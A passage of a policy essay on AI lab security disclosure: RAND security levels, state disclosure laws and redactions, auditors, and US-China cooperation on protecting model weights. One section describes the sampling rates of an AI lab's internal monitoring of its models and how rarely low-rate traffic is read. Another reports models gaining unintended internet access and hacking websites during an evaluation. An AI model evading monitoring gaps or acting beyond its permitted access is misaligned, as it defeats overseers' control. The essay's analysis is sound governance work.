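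Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterized the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report. One retelling, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), places both companies below SL3 and omits the possibility that one of them has reached it.

Anthropic's reply has some merit, because an outsider may mistake a hidden control for a missing one. But it is easier for outsiders to show that a lab falls short of a RAND level than to show that it meets one. Each level includes a long list of measures, so one confirmed gap is enough to show that a lab falls short, while showing that it meets the level requires checking every measure. Suppose a level has 40 measures and an outsider can check 15 of them, leaving 25 unverified. If the lab lacks four at random,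 the outsider has an 86% chance of finding at least one missing. If it lacks only one, the chance is 38%.

Outsiders could work out the main point without access. SL4 is meant to stop standard operations by leading states, and Anthropic had already written that states with new attack methods were out of scope. Its published policy also offers some evidence about SL3, where the attackers include disgruntled employees. Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It then changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Whether that puts the company below SL3 depends on how skilled a disgruntled employee RAND has in mind, but a careful reader of the footnote could have come close to the reported rating. Readers couldn't do this for a lab that never named the attackers it excludes.

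Outsiders can also learn from incidents, former employees, and lawful tests over the internet. These sources don't reveal whether a cap on outbound data covers every connection, or who can bypass two-person approval. Even a visitor with full access would have to try to defeat the controls to learn more than that they exist. If Anthropic thinks the rating is too low, it can give RAND or another assessor access and publish the new rating.

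Attackers probably learned little from the ratings themselves. A foreign intelligence service would have already assumed what they showed, or found out by trying to break in. A criminal syndicate might have learned slightly more, because SL3 is supposed to stop groups of that kind.

### What the rules let a lab withhold

Laws and voluntary commitments now require or encourage labs to disclose some of their security practices, and all of them leave room for secrets.

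| Rule | What the public gets | Who else checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, with redactions | The state receives incident reports; the law requires no audit |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A safety framework | The state receives incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | A safety framework, broadly as in California | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
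| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, for companies that sign it | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks | The European Commission's AI Office, which receives the full framework |
| White House accord of September 2026, voluntary | Not yet clear | Outside auditors, whom six companies agreed to hire by December 31, 2026 |

In California, a large developer's framework must cover how the developer secures the weights of unreleased models. The developer may redact what is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers should therefore learn that something is missing and roughly why. But the developer decides what is necessary,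 and nobody has to approve the redactions before publication.

The law has a larger gap in its definition of a critical safety incident, which includes the theft of a model's weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a foreign state quietly copied a lab's weights, the lab might not have to report it under that heading. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counted any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as a critical incident. That definition is better for this purpose because governments and other labs need to hear of a theft before the thief uses the model.

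Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, the public would have received a redacted safety protocol, while state officials could have requested one redacted only where federal law required it. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's.

The EU code similarly lets signatories remove passages from the public summary that would weaken safety or security measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. It also has each signatory define which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. A framework can satisfy rules like these without containing much. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the code, with sample language and blanks to fill in. The template is helpful,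 and it also shows that someone can write a good part of such a document without knowing anything about a particular company's defenses.

Anthropic's own policy on redactions is more specific than California's law. The company may redact text to comply with the law, protect intellectual property or privacy, or protect the public "by not disclosing information that could be exploited to cause harm". It promises to mark every redaction and to try to justify each one briefly, but warns that many justifications will be very general. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has one appendix that the company redacted in full.

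### Negligence behind a redaction, and gaps in plain view

A lab that has neglected its security has the same legal grounds for redaction as one that has been careful. A lab that says it withheld something to protect its cybersecurity may be hiding a subtle weakness that it will fix next week or an obvious one that it has ignored for a year. Outsiders can't tell which, and a lab with more embarrassing weaknesses has more reason to give this explanation. Hall and colleagues call the wider problem moral hazard. Customers rarely understand security well enough to demand it, so a company that saves money on it may face no consequences until something goes wrong.

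Anthropic's August report shows the opposite danger, because a dishonest employee, or an intruder with an employee's account, can learn from it which activity is less likely to be monitored. The company monitors how its models behave internally by having other models read a sample of the traffic. According to ai.rud.is, it published the sampling rates: 25% for consequential actions by models in its common coding tools, and 0.2% for some other internal traffic in which models use tools. The monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of ten actions sampled at 25%, but only a 2% chance of reading at least one of ten requests sampled at 0.2%.

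But the same numbers also gave honest readers something to object to. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, and ai.rud.is made this the center of its criticism. Anthropic can raise the sampling rate by using more computing power, and the published number is then useless to an attacker. Anthropic withheld the simple ways to switch the monitoring off, which are more dangerous to reveal, partly to keep them out of search indexes and the training data of future models. A model that reads about a gap in its own monitoring could exploit it.

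Once a lab fixes a security gap, it no longer has a security reason to redact information about it. Anthropic, for example, disclosed the missing filters after restoring them. California requires labs to keep the unredacted text for five years but doesn't require them to publish it once the danger has passed. A lab could voluntarily commit to publishing it by setting a review date for every security redaction. If a passage still had to stay secret after the third review, readers would have reason to ask whether the lab was working on the problem.

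A lab can also publish figures about its open security gaps without describing them. A statement such as "fourteen serious gaps, the oldest eleven months old" would help an attacker very little, since any attacker assumes that a large company has gaps, but it would embarrass a lab that fixes nothing. Someone else should grade the gaps, because the lab might be tempted to call serious ones minor.

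When a lab discloses its past failures, it can help other labs find their own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review its records. If OpenAI's failure had stayed secret, Anthropic might still not know about its own. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of the risk reports, but changed his mind because they contain so much alarming material that the company could have left out. He added that this is reassuring only if Anthropic isn't silently omitting the worst. Readers can't see that something was left out of the draft, as they can with a marked redaction.

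### Whether auditors can replace the public

An auditor who reads the full text can look for negligence and omissions without making the gaps public. How well this works depends on how many auditors there are, how skilled and independent they are, and what happens to their findings.

A few auditors with full access may be more likely to find a flaw than a large public with little access. Suppose three auditors each have a 40% chance of noticing a certain flaw, and 1,000 members of the public, who see only an outline, each have a 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one auditor finds it is 78%, compared with 63% for at least one member of the public. The auditors' figure assumes that they work differently from one another. If all three follow the same checklist, their combined chance may fall toward the 40% of a single auditor. The public is more varied and includes people no lab would think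 of hiring.

Labs also have few auditors to choose from. Anthropic names METR and the British and American government institutes as outside evaluators of its models, but concedes in its policy that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for the kind of review it wants. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month under the White House accord. If all six hire the same two or three firms, an intruder who breaks into one firm could read about the weaknesses of several labs. The minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the companies have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

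Anthropic's policy asks for reviewers with significant experience in evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, but such a person may not know whether a cloud network has an unguarded route out for data. The policy allows the company to divide a report among reviewers by expertise, and it would be wise to give the pages on weight security to professional penetration testers. Access makes a great difference to how much they can find. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since patched.

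The policy's rules on reviewers' independence are fairly strict. A reviewing organization may have no financial interest in Anthropic, its reviewers may have no close personal relationships with anyone there, and its income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic picks the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has to approve them. The policy is weaker on when a review must happen. It requires one only when a report covers models that could automate AI research and the redactions are so heavy that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. Either Anthropic's leaders or the trust can decide that the redactions are that heavy. The trust may also request a review in other cases, but according to Mowshowitz it had not requested one for the August report, despite the redacted caveats.

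Anthropic also uses internal reviewers. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and they know the systems better than any outside reviewer could. If each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking it within a year, as earlier examples assumed, the chance that at least one of 200 does is 18%. Anthropic also had a Claude model check the August draft for omissions and excessive redactions. A model can read the full text without adding another person who might leak it, but Anthropic trained the model and chose what to show it, so its approval isn't independent evidence.

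The best evidence that confidential review can work comes from two METR reviews of Anthropic reports. In a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) read the unredacted version of a report and told the public that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in another report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), which also drew on non-public material, concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. A reviewer bound by confidentiality can therefore contradict a lab in public and prompt a correction without revealing what the lab withheld.

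These reviews concerned what models might do, and weight security needs separate reviews. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside firm also checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The firm doesn't assess results, so a lab could pass with an approval system that any intruder can bypass. The Illinois audits could have the same weakness if auditors only compare a lab's conduct with its own framework, because a lab with modest goals would pass easily.

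Auditors can't replace public scrutiny of components that many organizations share, but they are a better substitute for it when they review a setup unique to one lab, provided that their verdict becomes public. A useful verdict on weight security would include which attackers the auditors assumed, how much access and time their testers had, how close the testers came to the weights, and how many serious gaps from the previous year the lab still hasn't closed.

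## What rival states could share about protecting weights

Each state is safer if its rival's labs have good security, because criminals who steal a dangerous model in one country can use it against the other. This gives states a reason to help each other protect models, even though labs would be especially reluctant to show their security plans to a rival government. Most of the best models and the largest computing clusters are in the United States and China, and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* argues that both countries want to prevent AI-enabled attacks on their infrastructure. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from nonstate actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*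 (2026).

Rival states also have reasons to steal from each other. Lohn (2026) told a commission of the US Congress in *Andrew Lohn Testimony* that China cannot try out Claude Mythos Preview, so it would have to steal the model to learn what it can do. He also said that stolen weights, algorithms or know-how would help China's own industry and weaken American companies. Each state would therefore like to be able to steal its rival's weights while the rival keeps them safe from everyone else.

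### What each side gains when one publishes a defense

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state counts losing its own weights to its rival as a loss of 10, getting the rival's weights as a gain of 4, and criminals stealing either country's weights as a loss of 6. One of the two states then publishes a defense.

If a defense still works once published, the publisher is as safe as before and the rival can adopt it. Suppose the yearly chance that criminals steal the rival's weights then falls from 20% to 5%, and the chance that the publisher's own spies steal them falls from 40% to 20%. If the defense depends on secrecy, as a fixed alarm threshold does, the rival gets nothing worth copying, but the yearly chance that it steals the publisher's weights might rise from 20% to 40%, and the chance that criminals do from 5% to 15%.

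| Defense | Effect of publishing it | Publisher | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives disclosure | Criminals steal from the rival less often | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| | The publisher steals from the rival less often | −0.8 | +2.0 |
| | Total | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| Does not survive disclosure | Criminals steal from the publisher more often | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| | The rival steals from the publisher more often | −2.0 | +0.8 |
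| | Total | −2.6 | +0.2 |

It is plainly a mistake to publish a defense that fails once people know it. Publishing a defense that still works once known is a much closer decision than Kerckhoffs's principle might suggest, because the publisher loses some of its ability to spy on the rival. If the publisher valued the rival's weights at 5 instead of 4, it would lose 0.1 by publishing. A state whose models are well ahead has less use for the rival's weights, and if it valued them at only 1, it would gain 0.7.

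A defense that stops criminals but not intelligence services avoids most of this conflict. RAND's SL3 roughly fits this description, since it should stop crime syndicates but not the leading state agencies. If the rival's lab moved up to SL3 and the publisher's spies could still get in as easily as before, each state would gain 0.9. This basis for cooperation is cynical but probably fairly stable. The weights would still be exposed to any third country with a capable intelligence service.

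### Locks on nuclear weapons

The usual precedent for helping a rival with security is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe. American inspectors in Germany and Turkey found armed aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and a single American sentry on the runway. *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (Executive Office of the President, 1962) outlines a crash program to fit PALs to American weapons in Europe.

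In an early design, a small receiver deep inside the weapon interrupted the arming circuit until the right code arrived. Engineers relied partly on obscurity, putting this switch where it was hard to reach and disguising it so that nobody could tell its purpose without the weapon's manual. Later designs permanently disabled the weapon if someone entered too many wrong codes or tried to get around the lock. By the late 1980s, specialists believed that a thief with the weapon, drawings and the skills of a national laboratory still could not set it off without the code.

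That is the test Kerckhoffs set for ciphers. The code could be short. Twelve digits give only about 40 bits, but if the lock allowed only ten attempts, a thief would have one chance in 100 billion of guessing it.

#### Who got them

The United States had an interest in Soviet weapons being under firm control, since an unauthorized launch would probably have been aimed at Americans. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) says that the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. In another account, the Americans first approached the Soviets in 1971, and the Soviets were not interested because they relied on people watching other people. Either way, the Americans were willing to explain the idea to their main enemy while keeping the technical details classified.

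The United States had helped France and Russia with sensitive points of nuclear security, but it was less willing with Pakistan. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration considered giving Pakistan PALs and decided against it, according to a *New York Times* report that Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) quotes. The newspaper cited legal restrictions. It also reported that the Pakistanis suspected American technology might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off their weapons, and a state has good reason to refuse a lock it can't inspect.

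#### Ding's explanation

*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines why the United States shared some nuclear safety technologies and withheld others. Ding's explanation depends largely on how complex the technology is. Early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons around them. More complex systems also require tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and can't fully write down. To pass it on, scientists from both countries have to talk at length about how a safety device fits into a real weapon, and such talks can reveal how the weapon works. The scientists are more likely to succeed if earlier contacts have already built trust between them.

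RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes that long-standing contact between experts makes later cooperation possible. Such contact is now scarce in the nuclear field. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing about ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both countries still met at the center in July 2026.

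### Where the comparison with weights fails

Better protection for Chinese weights would deprive American intelligence agencies of access they may want, whereas a lock on Soviet warheads did not hurt the United States, because it was not planning to steal and fire them. The loss of 0.8 in the table therefore has no counterpart in the nuclear case, which is the most serious weakness of the comparison.

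A PAL also stays on a weapon after it is stolen, but stolen weights have no built-in protection once someone has decrypted them. A lab therefore has to prevent the copying, which takes a system of people, networks and buildings. That system is much harder to explain to a rival than a switch in an arming circuit.

Nuclear states kept their bombs to themselves, but Chinese AI companies have typically let anyone download their weights, and a company that does so doesn't need advice on guarding them. This may be changing. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* describes China as moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed, and the United States as using export controls to decide which American models companies may release. If China adopts such a rule, the two countries' interests in weight security will be much more alike than they have been.

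Ding's point about tacit knowledge applies here. An engineer can explain a cap on outbound data in a few sentences, and RAND has published the idea, but putting one into practice is harder. An Anthropic engineer who helped a Chinese lab set one up would have trouble giving useful advice without describing Anthropic's own network. Practical experience is therefore more valuable to share than the written design, which the rival often already has, but it is also more dangerous to share.

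### What research on cooperation recommends

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical AI safety work that rivals might share: methods for verifying claims about AI systems, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They asked whether cooperation in each area would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, advance the rival's capabilities in particular, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor. They judged cooperation on verification and protocols to be easier. Protocols mostly consist of what everyone already knows, while joint testing may require giving the rival access to a model or revealing how to draw out its full capabilities.

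They placed weight security among the protocols. They thought each lab's specific measures have to stay confidential, but countries could work together on cryptographic methods for very large files and on common specifications for the hardware modules that hold keys. They also suggested developing ways for a third party to confirm that a lab protects its weights suitably without seeing them, much as nuclear inspectors check a plant. They cited the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as a precedent, because countries have used it to agree on security requirements for cryptographic modules while keeping their own implementations secure.

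Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that their list of four risks is complete, and it omits the loss of a chance to spy on the rival. In the table, that loss almost cancels the publisher's gain, so a government could accept their whole analysis and still refuse to share a good defense.

RAND is more cautious, suggesting that the United States may do better to avoid technical matters with China and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting, so that it does not help China's AI become more capable. That worry is reasonable for defenses that would reveal algorithmic insights. But whether a subject is technical is a poor guide to whether it is safe to share for weight security. AES is highly technical and has been public for decades. An incident report with no technical content can reveal to a rival which lab an intruder has just broken into.

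The two governments have so far kept mostly to the subjects RAND considers safer. In September 2026 the United States proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the presidents' summit in Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement. In November, Bessent said the dialogue would let the two sides exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Neither side committed to slowing AI development. Some American critics believe any talks with China could backfire, as Semafor reported in May, and even some who see value in the talks are wary of trusting China.

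### Equipment that both sides can inspect

If two states agreed on limits, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a minimum level of weight security, each would want to check that the other was complying. The device used for checking would have to satisfy both the inspected state, which fears that it will collect more than agreed, and the inspecting state, which fears that it will report compliance when there is none. A secret design can't reassure both states, because whoever built the device could have hidden something in it.

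The Open Skies Treaty handled this problem for cameras. Its members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, using only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance, which for ordinary cameras was 30 centimeters. Before a flight, the observed country could inspect the aircraft to make sure it carried nothing else. It could also insist on supplying the aircraft, in which case the observing country could check the equipment on board. Members did not need to trust each other's cameras, because they knew how much detail the cameras could record and could confirm that nobody had changed them.

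In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for inspecting AI chips. A chip's built-in software would occasionally save a record of the weights held in its memory, and the developer would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how those weights came about. Inspectors would then check a sample of chips for records that matched no declared run. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of them.

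Both states would need to see the code that makes these records. The developer's state would want to know that the code can't send the weights abroad, and the inspectors would want to know that nobody can switch it off. A signed attestation could show that the chip runs the agreed code, but only if both sides trust the chip, which is difficult when one of them designed it. Bucknall and colleagues point to proposals for verification hardware that doesn't depend on the details of the AI chip. Such a device could be simple enough for both sides to understand completely, and neither would have to hand over its chip designs.

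Publishing the design doesn't prove that a particular device follows it. Inspectors can check for tampering by taking apart a random sample. Suppose a state builds 20 supposedly identical devices, and inspectors randomly pick ten to take apart and put the other ten into service. If the state has tampered with two of the 20, the inspectors have a 76% chance of picking at least one of them. If it has tampered with five, the chance is 98%. The inspectors still have to recognize the tampering, which is easier with a simple device.

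#### What inspection teaches an attacker

Each side also learns from joint inspection how to defeat the device. The inspected state has the full design and many hours alone with the equipment, so it is at least as well placed as the researchers who extracted the TETRA ciphers. Since attacks on protected memory are already cheap, no one should rely on existing confidential computing hardware to catch a state determined to cheat.

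Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors who enter a data center to count chips may also learn what hardware it contains, where that hardware is vulnerable, and what security systems guard the building. This information would be useful to a spy planning to steal the weights. American officials made a similar complaint about the Open Skies Treaty when the United States announced in 2020 that it would leave, accusing Russia of using pictures taken under the treaty to choose targets. Russia left the following year.

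Another difficulty is that a state may not want to report a flaw it finds in a shared device. It wants the flaw fixed if its rival might use it to cheat, but wants to keep it secret if it might use the flaw itself. Park and Park's model divides those who search for flaws into honest and malicious, and a state in an agreement is partly both. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in the open, with large bug bounties, to make it more likely that someone discovers a hidden backdoor. Independent researchers have no agreement to cheat on, so they have less reason to hide what they find.

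These problems make joint inspection harder, but keeping the device secret would not avoid them. The host state could still take it apart, and the inspecting state would lose the help of outsiders who might have found the flaws first. A better precaution is to use different security chips in the device that checks an agreement and the servers that hold the weights, so that a state that learns to defeat the device has not also learned to steal the weights. Inspectors can also examine the device at the entrance to the data center, so they never see the rooms where the weights are.

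### What to share and what to withhold

States can share designs whose security depends on secret keys, such as methods for encrypting weights, the checks a key server makes before it releases a key, and specifications for the modules that store keys. A rival that studies these designs learns how to protect its own weights but gets very little help stealing anyone else's. States can also share general rules that don't depend on keys, such as capping outbound data and requiring two people's approval, because these remain nearly as effective when disclosed.

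Site details, by contrast, should stay private because they help an attacker and are of little use to a defender elsewhere. Knowing which building holds an American lab's weights, or which product runs its approval system, does not help a Chinese lab protect its own weights. Current indicators of an attack should also stay private, since the rival may be behind the attack and would learn what the lab has noticed. An incident alert can leave these indicators out, because the other country can prepare if it knows which model was stolen and what that model can do. It does not need to know how the thieves got in.

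Unfixed flaws need a little more care. A lab should keep a flaw in its own system secret until the repair is complete. But a flaw in a commercial product may affect both countries' labs. If one state reports it to the manufacturer under coordinated disclosure, its rival gets the fix at the same time as other customers, without a separate agreement.

Sharing even a sound general design has a drawback, however, if it helps a rival hide a dangerous model from outside scrutiny. The defenses that stop a thief from copying weights also stop an employee from leaking evidence that the model is unsafe, and they make it harder for foreign intelligence services to find out what the lab has built. Other countries might then learn about a dangerous model only when it caused harm. Former American officials said in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talks on AI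 safety are valuable partly for what they reveal about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A government that relies on such information has reason to hesitate before helping a rival improve its security.

The objection is weak for measures up to SL3, which leave a capable intelligence service with a good chance of getting in, but much stronger for SL4 and SL5. A government that refused to discuss those two levels would withhold less than it might think, because RAND has already published the lists of measures. The government still controls the practical help a lab would need to build such defenses, and could reserve it for a rival that agrees to let inspectors test the models they protect.
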